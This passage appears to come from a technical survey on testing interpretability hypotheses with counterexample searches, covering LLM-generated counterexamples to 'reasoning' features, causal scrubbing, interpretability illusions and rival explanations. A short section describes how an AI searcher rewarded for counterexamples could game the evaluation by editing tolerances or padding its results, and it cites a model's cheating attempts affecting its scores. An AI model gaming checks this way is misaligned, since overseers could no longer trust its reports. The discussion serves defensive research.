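The paper's headline figure is that insertion moved 45% to 90% of the candidates across the 14 main configurations, counting all three token-driven groups. The share fell to 43% with the older Gemma 2 models and rose to 95% and 96% with the two alternative rankings. The strongest group alone made up 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations, but only 1% to 2% on the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B.

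These percentages may overstate the share of labels that insertion refuted, because an effect of 0.2 is a shift of only a fifth of a standard deviation, which a person who had set a tolerance in advance might well accept. The paper compares activation levels for one configuration of Gemma-3-12B. The candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, while the medians were 26, 69 and 144. Insertion therefore closed nearly all of the gap between the means but less than half of the gap between the medians. Still, a feature that tracked reasoning shouldn't react much to a change of only three words in 64.

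### A language model that writes the counterexamples

Insertion can't explain features that respond to longer patterns, such as a sentence structure. For features in the context-dependent group, Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the searcher. They sampled up to 20 features per configuration and ran the following loop for each.

1. Gemini receives the tokens that most activate the feature, some reasoning passages that strongly activate it, and the activation at every token in them.
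2. It proposes a pattern that the feature might be detecting.
3. It writes five passages that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning passages that keep the meaning but change the style.
4. A program runs all ten texts through the target model and records the feature's highest activation in each.
5. A passage without reasoning counts as a false positive if its activation is above a threshold τ, which is half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if its activation is below 0.1τ.
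6. The loop stops when there are at least three valid false positives and three valid false negatives, or after ten rounds.
7. Gemini looks at all the evidence and decides whether the feature is a genuine reasoning feature, and with how much confidence.

If a feature's maximum activation is 600, for example, a false positive has to activate it above 300 and a false negative has to leave it below 30. A text that falls between those thresholds counts as neither.

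Gemini analysed 248 features from the main configurations and judged none of them genuine, with high confidence for 236. Another 126 analyses, covering the additional models and rankings, also found no genuine features. The search took 2.4 rounds on average and no more than two rounds for 75% of the features, but the paper gives these statistics for only 153 features and doesn't explain the difference from 248. Three of the 153 reached the ten-round limit, which seems hard to reconcile with the statement that every feature had systematic false positives and false negatives.

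Many of the individual counterexamples are convincing. Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B activates on passages that plan the solution to an arithmetic problem. Gemini guessed that it detects the phrase "First, I need to", and wrote a passage that begins "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." The feature activated as strongly on this passage as on real problem-solving. It did not activate on a paraphrase that explained, without that phrase, how to add Olivia's 7 marbles to the 2 she found. Both results contradict the hypothesis that the feature detects arithmetic reasoning.

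For some features, Gemini returned to using trigger words. One of its passages describes a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle, with the suspected trigger words in bold. Earlier tests that inserted only three tokens at a time had missed these features, but a text with ten or more trigger words was enough to activate them. The adaptive search found such texts because Gemini saw which texts had failed and could add more trigger words.

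The program carefully measures how strongly the feature activated on each text, but it relies on the model that wrote the text to judge that it contains no reasoning. In one text counted as a false positive for another feature, the narrator needs to find out whether the car's tyres are properly inflated, decides to look for the recommended pressure on the door label, and works out which tyre looks low. This is fairly ordinary practical reasoning, so a feature that tracked every kind of reasoning should activate on it.

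The false negatives have the opposite problem. For a feature that activates on passages planning how to answer questions about AI, one supposed paraphrase is a single statement that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what users want. It contains the conclusion but none of the steps that led to it, so it's hardly surprising that the feature did not activate.

### Could any feature have passed?

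The procedure makes it hard for a feature to pass. In the second step, Gemini has to name a linguistic or structural pattern, so from the start it looks for an explanation other than reasoning. It can also write up to 50 false-positive candidates, and only three have to succeed to meet that half of the stopping rule. A feature that wrongly activated on only one in ten texts written specifically to trigger it would be quite impressive, but in 50 attempts it would still produce at least three false positives about 89% of the time.

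The final verdict is also separate from the stopping rule, and Ma and colleagues set no numerical standard for it. Gemini could have called a feature genuine after finding three counterexamples of each kind, if it considered them minor. It never did so in 374 analyses, so we don't know what would have led it to that verdict.

A positive control would help to answer this. Researchers would run a feature already known to deserve its label through the same procedure and check that it passes. The paper and its appendices don't report such a control. Without one, the result "none genuine" could equally mean that none of these features tracks reasoning, as the argument about sparsity would predict, or that the procedure would reject any feature.

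Two controls would be easy to run. The researchers could take a feature for something easier to define, such as French text, and ask Gemini to refute the label "French". If Gemini called that feature a confound too, the procedure would be too harsh. For reasoning, they could replace the feature's activations with people's ratings of how much reasoning each text contains, without telling the raters what the text was for. If the human ratings also failed on passages like the one about tyres, no feature could pass the test.

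In one experiment that doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement, the researchers amplified each of the top three candidates in Gemma-3-12B while it answered hard questions from a mathematics competition (AIME) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA). One feature lowered accuracy on the science test from 37.9% to 13.6%, another to 20.2%, and none of the three improved accuracy on either test. The abstract calls these "minimal changes", which is hard to reconcile with the largest drops. The results are compatible with the features being verbal cues, but pushing a real reasoning feature to twice its maximum might also disrupt the model. Ma and colleagues say that steering a model this way isn't a reliable indicator here.

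None of this undermines individual refutations such as the one of feature 4010, which anyone can rerun, but the missing control matters for the general claim that no candidate in any of these configurations tracks reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit this claim to single features selected by comparing activations. They leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, or that some features respond to both a cue and the reasoning that goes with it.

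### Several explanations at once

Gemini usually had one alternative explanation for each feature. A searcher with several can look for texts where their predictions differ, so that each result counts against at least one of them. This is useful for the short labels that language models give to features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) calls these labels superficial and oversimplified, citing earlier work on the problem, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025).

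*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system of agents that searches for counterexamples to hypotheses about a model's features. One agent finds candidate features and another explains them. The explaining agent starts with one or more hypotheses, which a person can supply. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't, then measures the activations. It ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, looks at where each did worst, and proposes revisions. It stops when the same hypothesis stays on top, its score hardly improves, and new control prompts turn up no further counterexamples, or when its budget runs out.

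For one feature in a Gemma 2 model, the initial label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". If the label were right, English posts about broken computers should activate the feature. The agent found that informal French was the main trigger, and all four revised hypotheses mentioned French. For another feature, the agent couldn't choose between explanations involving computer code and those involving scientific text, so it reported both and marked the feature as probably responding to several unrelated things.

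The paper's main statistic is how often a revised hypothesis ranked above the original label.

| Language model behind the agent | Original label ranked first | A revised hypothesis ranked first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently beats the original label, but their figures give little evidence that revision helps in general. The agent made up to four revisions, and if the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and for GPT-4o mini the original label came first nearly twice as often as expected by chance. Revision did clearly help with the French feature.

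The measures don't always reward precise hypotheses. Four of the seven rely on a language model's judgement. For one of these, the system highlights one or two random words in an activating text and asks a model whether, according to the hypothesis, they are responsible for the activation. Each "yes" raises the score, and a vague hypothesis will get more of them than a precise one because almost any word fits it.

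For a person who supplies their own hypothesis, the ranking is also less useful than a list of failures, because a hypothesis can rank first out of five and still be wrong. The 12 control prompts are also a small sample. If the hypothesis fails on 5% of prompts like these, a sample of 12 will contain no failures about 54% of the time. The agent may do better because it chooses its prompts in response to earlier failures, but the paper doesn't measure how often it misses a counterexample.

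### The search on the toy model

The researcher's hypothesis about the toy model is wrong only on the 10 inputs with three equal digits, so each random input has a 1% chance of exposing the flaw. A sample of 59 random inputs would expose a flaw that affects 5% of inputs about 95% of the time, but it misses this one 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹). Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes 300 random inputs.

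Ranking would find all ten failures if the researcher ran the model on every input, which is feasible here only because there are so few inputs. A searcher that tries inputs with an obvious pattern, such as (0, 0, 0), (1, 2, 3) or (5, 5, 5), finds the flaw at once.

An adaptive searcher can then work out what went wrong. It changes one digit at a time, trying (5, 5, 6), (5, 6, 5) and (6, 5, 5), and the model answers True each time, as predicted. It then tries (7, 7, 7), and the prediction fails again. After half a dozen runs, it can suggest that the model does something different when all three digits are equal. A sample of 300 random inputs would contain about three failures, and the researcher would still have to spot what they have in common.

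This works because the flaw has a pattern that a person or a language model would think of. If part C instead flipped the answer on ten arbitrary inputs, such as (7, 0, 2) and (1, 8, 5), a searcher that tried 59 patterned inputs would miss the flaw about as often as one that drew 59 at random.

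## Searching for interventions and rival explanations

Two mechanisms can give the same output on every input and differ only under intervention, like the networks that add three numbers in different orders. XOR is a simple enough example to list every case. It is 1 if exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. Suppose two networks each compute XOR with two hidden units. In network 1, the units compute "a or b" and "a and b", and the answer is 1 if the first unit is 1 and the second is 0. In network 2, they compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", and the answer is 1 if either unit is 1.

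| Input (a, b) | Hidden units in network 1 | Hidden units in network 2 | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher believes that network 2 works like network 1. No input will contradict this, but the searcher can run network 2 on (1, 1) and copy in the second unit's activation from a run on (1, 0). If the researcher were right, this would change the second unit from 1 to 0 and the answer from 0 to 1. But in network 2 the second unit is 0 on both inputs, so the answer stays 0. There are 32 ways to choose a base input, a source input and a unit to swap, and 12 of them give different answers in the two networks.

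### An adversary that adds detail

Causal scrubbing tests hypotheses with interventions, but Redwood Research acknowledges that it can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. The researchers attributed the known cases of incorrect hypotheses passing the test to neglected correlations, which made the scrubbed model look better than it should. They sketched a remedy that they credit largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

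Under this scheme, called adversarial validation, one side states a hypothesis and calculates its scrubbed score. An adversary then adds to the hypothesis by claiming that some further piece of information matters to the model. If any addition moves the score considerably in either direction, the original hypothesis left out something important.

The scheme combines the two sides' claims with an operation called the join. Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist", a list of forbidden swaps. The join of two hypotheses permits a swap only if both permit it, so its blacklist contains everything on either list. An equivalent method is to give the two interpretation graphs the same shape, adding steps that do nothing where necessary, and label each node with a pair of values, one from each hypothesis. A matched swap is then permitted only between inputs that agree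 on both values.

The guessing game shows how this works. The false hypothesis that the model gives the correct answer in HARD rounds scored 2.625 points instead of 0.25, because some HARD rounds borrowed a lucky guess from an EASY round. Suppose the adversary adds that the type of round matters. Under the join, a HARD round can borrow only from other HARD rounds, where the model always says "I don't know" and scores 0. An EASY round can borrow only from EASY rounds with the same guess, so its average stays at 0.5. The predicted score falls from 2.625 to

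(0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25

A drop this large shows that the original hypothesis was missing something.

The adversary needs some freedom to choose what to add. In the earlier example of effects that cancel, a hypothesis that mentions only the name-mover heads predicts the true total of 5 points. Adding only the unnoticed heads raises the prediction to 6, and adding only the negative heads lowers it to 4. Adding both brings the prediction back to 5, so the test doesn't reveal the omission.

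Whether adversarial validation exposes the flip in the three-digit toy model depends on the measure, as it does in ordinary causal scrubbing. The adversary could add that part C checks for three equal digits, so that C's activation can only come from an input with the same value for C. If the score is average accuracy, adversarial validation would not expose the flip, because causal scrubbing draws C's activation with its usual frequency whatever the adversary forbids. C therefore flips the answer in 1% of runs, and the score stays at 99%. If the researcher compares the two models input by input, the addition reduces the average difference from 1.98% to zero.

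The adversary can also fail against a very uninformative hypothesis. The hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no real swaps, so no addition can change its score. The researchers tentatively proposed a budget for how much a hypothesis may restrict the random swaps, but they hadn't worked this out.

The main unsolved problem is that the adversary may want to rewrite the network so that it takes different steps but gives the same output on every input. Researchers do this themselves, for instance when they split a head's output into an estimate and a remainder. Suppose the original hypothesis concerns a network that calculates x + y and then multiplies the sum by z. The adversary rewrites the calculation as x × z + y × z and makes a claim about the step x × z. The original graph has no such step, so the claim can't become an extra restriction on the original swaps.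 In some cases, the two graphs can't be spliced together, so the join is undefined. The researchers considered this a "pretty bad problem" because rewriting is so useful in practice, and said that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for a while without solving it.

### Defeasible reasoning

Redwood's researchers had hoped to check explanations of neural networks as strictly as a proof checker such as Lean checks mathematics. They gave this up because they think such explanations rest on defeasible reasoning, meaning arguments that are good enough to accept for now but that a later argument might overturn. Unlike a proof, a high scrubbed score is a reason to believe a hypothesis only until someone points out a correlation that the hypothesis ignores.

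They also guessed, without proof, that no efficient algorithm could reject every false explanation, because the problem is probably NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. Randomising everything the hypothesis doesn't mention would be a simple check if ignoring a correlation could only lower the score, but the guessing game shows that it can also raise the score. The formal proofs of Hadad and colleagues don't contradict this guess, because they cover only small regions around chosen inputs to small networks.

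### Activations the network never produces

An agent that can choose any intervention may choose a misleading one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even replacing part of one ordinary activation with part of another can produce an abnormal one. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and always lies within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). If a researcher combines the first number from one with the second number from the other, the result is (r, r), which lies outside the circle at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen when the activations fill a region of almost any shape, except a box lined up with the axes. They also found abnormal activations with three common methods of intervening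 on language models.

They call such a change harmless if the later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Such a pathway may lead the network to the expected answer in a way it doesn't normally use, or change its behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't reveal. Whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being tested. For example, a change that has no effect on a layer's total output can still mislead someone who is studying individual weights. Grant and colleagues reduced the abnormality by adding a penalty for unnatural activations when training the intervention, but they regard this as a first step.

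Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave the best-known example of a pernicious change. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and combines them into an output:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first hidden value carries x but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third does the work. Now suppose a researcher treats the direction (1, 1, 0) as a feature and patches it from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1. Patching a direction changes only the part of the activation that lies along it. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

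2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The direction only appears to carry x, because the patch used the difference in the disconnected value to switch on the dormant value, which is never 2 in a normal run.

A search for counterexamples can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher claims that only the third value matters. The claim holds on every normal run, but the patch changes the output without changing the third value. The patch counts as a counterexample only if the scope allows the state (3, 2, 1). If the scope allows only hidden values copied whole from real runs, the searcher can't reach this state, because the second value is always 0 in those runs.

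Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in the activations so that patching it has the effect a hypothesis predicts. The patch was meant to make the model choose the repeated name by reversing its information about which of the two names came first. They tried this in an MLP layer, which processes each token separately, and in the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their outputs. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP layer.

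| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the model's preference for the correct name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

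A reduction of 100% would mean the model favored neither name. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP layer's activations don't affect its output, so many directions there can be disconnected from the output. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the learned MLP direction, most of its effect vanished, but the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. They concluded that the residual stream really represents the order of the names, and that the MLP result was an "interpretability illusion".

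### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the patches reveal real facts about the network, and that the test for an illusion can classify a good explanation as one.

Their example was the third value in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct explanation. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculated that patching with the remainder alone, from x = 5 into x = 1, gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they used the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the remainder spans, which means scaling it to length one first. The hidden values are then (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is

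2 × 1.6 + 1 × 1.8 = 5

so the correct direction passes the test after all. However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) has a remainder along the same line, so it passes too. Wu and colleagues were therefore right that the test is unreliable in this network, but for a different reason.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch switched only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the other measure can be large when the behaviour hardly changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it halves the model's preference, but the answer stays the same. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it might not work for any other fact.

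Makelov and colleagues had partly answered the first point in their paper. Several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the same signal, so a part that consistently removes half of the model's preference is important even if it rarely switches the answer alone. They had also acknowledged that the distinction between the correct and misleading directions is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden values swaps them, but argued that in a real model the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

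The first two rows of their table are better evidence against the MLP direction than the decomposition is. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model choose the correct name, while patching one direction in it had a large effect the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the output changes from patching each part separately add up, to a first approximation, to the change from patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction.

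Training can encourage this. In a movie-review task with six small models, standard DAS found directions that moved the output two to almost five times as far as switching the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of switching the input instead of rewarding ever larger effects. By their standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues presented as a success had a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole stream.

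### Detecting a hidden pathway

In real models, nobody knows which interventions work through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit had a threshold that none of the test prompts reached, so the models' answers to those prompts stayed the same. Liu and Chen then intervened on the models and switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

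They trained DAS on the altered models with a task about choosing "he" or "she". When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from a planted pathway. This can happen because a hidden pathway that produces the right answer satisfies DAS's training objective. An AI agent that keeps trying interventions until one contradicts the hypothesis may find unnatural states for the same reason.

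On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that the distance to the nearest normal activation was worse than guessing at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway. The activations involved were, if anything, closer to normal than the others, so the obvious safeguard of rejecting patched activations that are far from normal ones would not have helped.

Their own check records the range of activations for each neuron later in the network, across normal runs that give the same answer. It then reruns the intervention with each of these neurons held inside its range and measures how much of the effect disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathways showed up as abnormal activity in individual neurons. When each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, the score on the three larger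 models dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70. A more elaborate version helped in most of these cases.

Hidden pathways may be rare in unaltered models. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in individual neurons, although the check can't rule out unusual combinations of activity across neurons. In one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but there the researchers had barred DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information.

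A searcher could run the same check on any intervention that seems to contradict a hypothesis. If the contradiction disappears when the later neurons stay within their normal ranges, the searcher has probably found a fact about unusual states, which the hypothesis may not cover. Whoever states the hypothesis should say whether it covers them. Even an unnatural patch can support the claim that setting a direction changes the answer, but the claim that the model uses that direction when it reads ordinary sentences needs evidence from states that occur in ordinary sentences.

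### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation may survive even if every intervention is fair. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and searched for explanations in two ways.

First, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that got every answer right. For each circuit, they listed all the ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fit the neurons' activations. There were 536 per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention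 accuracy of 100%, including some for both algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same strategy but give different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more gates made no significant difference. Selecting the simplest explanations still left more than one.

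Some of the explanations in these counts needn't conflict. A network may have spare capacity, so that several circuits are each sufficient to produce the answer. The logic-gate labels only had to fit the neurons' activations on ordinary inputs, without interventions. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because they passed the same kind of intervention test that separated the two XOR networks at the start of this section. The swaps distinguished those mechanisms because both hypotheses made claims about the same units. In the trained network, two algorithms can each fit a different group of neurons, so a swap in one group may not test a claim about the other.

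A searcher that tests one of these alignments in isolation will therefore never refute it, even with unlimited time. It has to construct a rival explanation that passes the same tests, then find an intervention for which the two predict different outputs. This is possible only if the hypotheses also specify which parts don't matter. Suppose two hypotheses involve different units in the same layer, and according to each, the layer's other units are irrelevant. The searcher copies in activations for the first hypothesis's units from an input whose answer is 0, and for the second's from an input whose answer is 1. The first hypothesis predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, so this run refutes at least one of them.

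This doesn't work if the two hypotheses share units, since a unit can't hold two activations at once. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' example of identical voters, any majority is enough to decide the result, and any two majorities share at least one voter. The searcher would instead have to show that voters outside the named majority also contribute.

There may be no intervention that separates two explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. One response is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the model well enough for its purpose. Méloux and colleagues read the reply by Wu and colleagues partly as a defence of this view. If people need a unique explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for every part of the network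 and give causal reasons for leaving any part out.

Their networks are tiny, so the problem might be milder in a language model. But they also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. Until someone does, a searcher that finds a rival it can't distinguish from the original hypothesis should report it, even if it has found no counterexample.

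## Checking a reported counterexample and revising the hypothesis

When a searcher reports a counterexample, the person who stated the hypothesis has to check the report before changing anything.

1. Rerun the case from the raw texts, with code that the searcher didn't write. The report therefore has to include every input and the layer, head and token position of every swap.
2. Confirm that the case lies inside the scope, using the rule that the person wrote down before the search.
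3. Confirm that the deviation exceeds the tolerance, and repeat the measurement if any part of it is random.
4. Test the test code. If it replaces no activations, the model should give its normal output for the base input. If it replaces all of them, the model should give its output for the source input.
5. Undo the changes one at a time to find the smallest version that still fails.

Even published failures are worth rerunning. For the ten worst IOI pairs in their freely mixed sample, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list the divergence and, from a further run, the most likely answers of the model and the circuit. In two of the ten, the circuit and the model have the same top answer, but the divergences are 13.50 and 13.35. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so the circuit must give its top answer a probability of at least 1/50,257. That answer can therefore add at most ln(50,257), or about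 10.8, to the divergence, and the model gives the other tokens too little probability to plausibly account for the rest. Either the divergences or the listed answers are probably wrong.

The scope check matters for one of these two pairs. Its corrupted sentence begins "Then, Joseph and Joseph went to the garden", so a rule requiring different names would exclude the pair.

Noise is a bigger problem for a searcher than for a fixed test, because the searcher reports the most extreme of many measurements. A model computes nearly the same numbers each time it runs on a given text, but a measurement can also depend on randomly sampled text or on someone's ratings. If the searcher tries enough cases, one will probably exceed the tolerance by chance. Measuring the reported case again will nearly always expose the error.

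The activation threshold for a false positive can depend on the sample. Ma and colleagues, for example, set it at half of the feature's maximum activation on their reasoning passages. A text that activates the feature at 350 then counts as a false positive if the maximum is 600, but not if the sample includes one passage at 800. It is better to choose a fixed number before the search starts.

The last check narrows down what causes the failure, which makes the counterexample more useful. The worst freely mixed IOI pair differs in its names, place and object, so the person can make the places match, then the objects, and see whether the failure persists. They can also reduce the number of heads they intervene on. The circuit leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. If the person restores half of these to their normal activations and the failure disappears, the heads responsible are in that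 half. If only one head is responsible, seven rounds of halving will find it, but the method can stall if the failure depends on two heads together.

### Invalid and gamed counterexamples

A rerun cannot settle whether a text "contains reasoning", because that is a classification. Suppose a feature tracks reasoning perfectly, and a searcher writes 50 texts that are meant to contain none. If five contain some reasoning by mistake, the feature will correctly activate on them, and the procedure will record five false positives, two more than Ma and colleagues' stopping rule requires.

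The person can reduce this problem by defining the disputed word more precisely and having other people apply the definition. *From Input to Output* (2026), which describes an agent that explains sparse autoencoder features, calls for hypotheses that state what they exclude. A definition of "reasoning" could include choosing between options by comparing facts and exclude stating a conclusion without the steps. This would settle whether the passage about the tyres and the one-sentence paraphrase about AI systems count as reasoning. In the same paper, the human annotators don't see the language model's scores, so that their ratings are independent. In a search for counterexamples, the raters also shouldn't know whether the feature activated, and the person should set aside any text the raters disagree about.

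A searcher rewarded for finding counterexamples also has a reason to produce bad ones. METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. A searcher could edit the tolerance, interpret the hypothesis in a way nobody intended, submit fifty variants of one failure, or rely on activations that the network never normally produces. The final check should run where the searcher can't change the code, and the searcher should get credit only for distinct failures that pass all five checks.

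Another AI agent could do some of this checking. *The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, which evaluates interpretability research by examining the code and data as well as the paper. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. It is useful for finding faulty test code, but it disagrees with human judges often enough that a person still has to decide contested cases.

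### Duhem's problem

A counterexample that passes every check still doesn't show which belief was wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis only makes predictions together with other assumptions. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to A₃ are the other assumptions and O is the predicted result, the argument runs:

If H, A₁, A₂ and A₃ are all true, then O.

O did not happen.

So at least one of H, A₁, A₂ and A₃ is false.

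For a mechanistic hypothesis, A₁ might be the mapping between the parts of the explanation and the parts of the network. A₂ might be that the dataset represents the task, and A₃ that the ablation removes information without disturbing anything else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from astronomy. When Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit.

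Interpretability researchers have an easier time than astronomers, because they can change one assumption, leave the rest alone and run the network again.

| Possible fault | What to change | Sign that this was the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Fit a new alignment on part of the data | The same algorithm passes on the rest of the data |
| Dataset | Rerun the case with many other source texts and sentence patterns | Only a few of them cause the failure |
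| Ablation method | Use another fair replacement, or hold later neurons within their normal ranges | The failure disappears |
| Hypothesis | All of the above | The failure remains |

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made this kind of comparison by rerunning their test with matched prompt pairs. The average divergence for IOI was much lower, so the free mixing seems to have caused most of the original divergence. However, all ten of the worst prompts listed for the free pairs say that two people "went to the" place, while all ten for the matched pairs say that they "had a lot of fun at the" place. If the two runs used different sentence patterns throughout, the wording could explain some of the drop. Rerunning the free mixing on the second pattern would settle this.

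According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, Duhem limited his claim to physics and thought that some sciences could test their principles more directly. The same distinction applies in interpretability. Testing the claim that a model always answers with the name that occurs once requires few other assumptions, so a wrong answer counts almost entirely against the claim itself. All three assumptions are needed to test whether certain heads carry the information about which name to avoid.

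### Repairing a hypothesis or protecting it

Once the person decides that the hypothesis is at fault, they can add a component to it, restrict its scope, loosen its tolerance or abandon it. The first three nearly always resolve the known counterexample, so resolving it is little evidence that the revision is right.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos showed how this goes wrong in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue about a theorem on polyhedra (solids with flat faces). The theorem says that

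V − E + F = 2

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One student proposes a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, which gives 4. Another replies that this isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and the hollow cube has two. The first student then joins two pyramids along an edge to make a single surface, which gives 3, and the definition changes again. A star-shaped solid gives −6, and a picture frame gives 0. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". One student sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as any solid for which the equation holds. The equivalent in interpretability is to limit a circuit's scope to the prompts on which it agrees with the model.

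Lakatos also distinguishes between global counterexamples, which refute the conjecture itself, and local ones, which refute only a step in its proof. If a circuit gives the right answers but one of its heads doesn't do what the researcher said, the counterexample is local. *An Examination of Counterexamples* describes what comes next in Lakatos's method as finding the "guilty lemma", the step of the proof that failed. For a circuit, this means finding the part whose description was wrong and correcting that description instead of dropping the whole hypothesis.

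In his later work, Lakatos gave a standard for judging revisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims by adjusting a "protective belt" of other assumptions. He thought this was often reasonable, and that astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory despite the problem with Mercury. A series of revisions is progressive if each version predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only explain away failures after they happen.

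### A worked case: kisses and necklaces

For the IOI circuit's apparent trouble with romantic objects, the four options look like this:

| Revision | New claim | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Add a component | The circuit also includes heads that respond to romantic objects | Romantic objects that weren't in the dataset |
| Restrict the scope | The original circuit explains prompts without kisses or necklaces | New prompts with the other six objects |
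| Loosen the tolerance | The original circuit may deviate further from the model | Whether clearly wrong circuits now pass too |
| Abandon the claim | None | Another explanation of the behaviour |

Loosening the tolerance is the least attractive option here. To accept the worst matched pair, the researcher would have to allow a divergence of 8.83. If the model gave a name a probability of 1, a circuit that gave the same name a probability of 1 in 6,800 would then pass.

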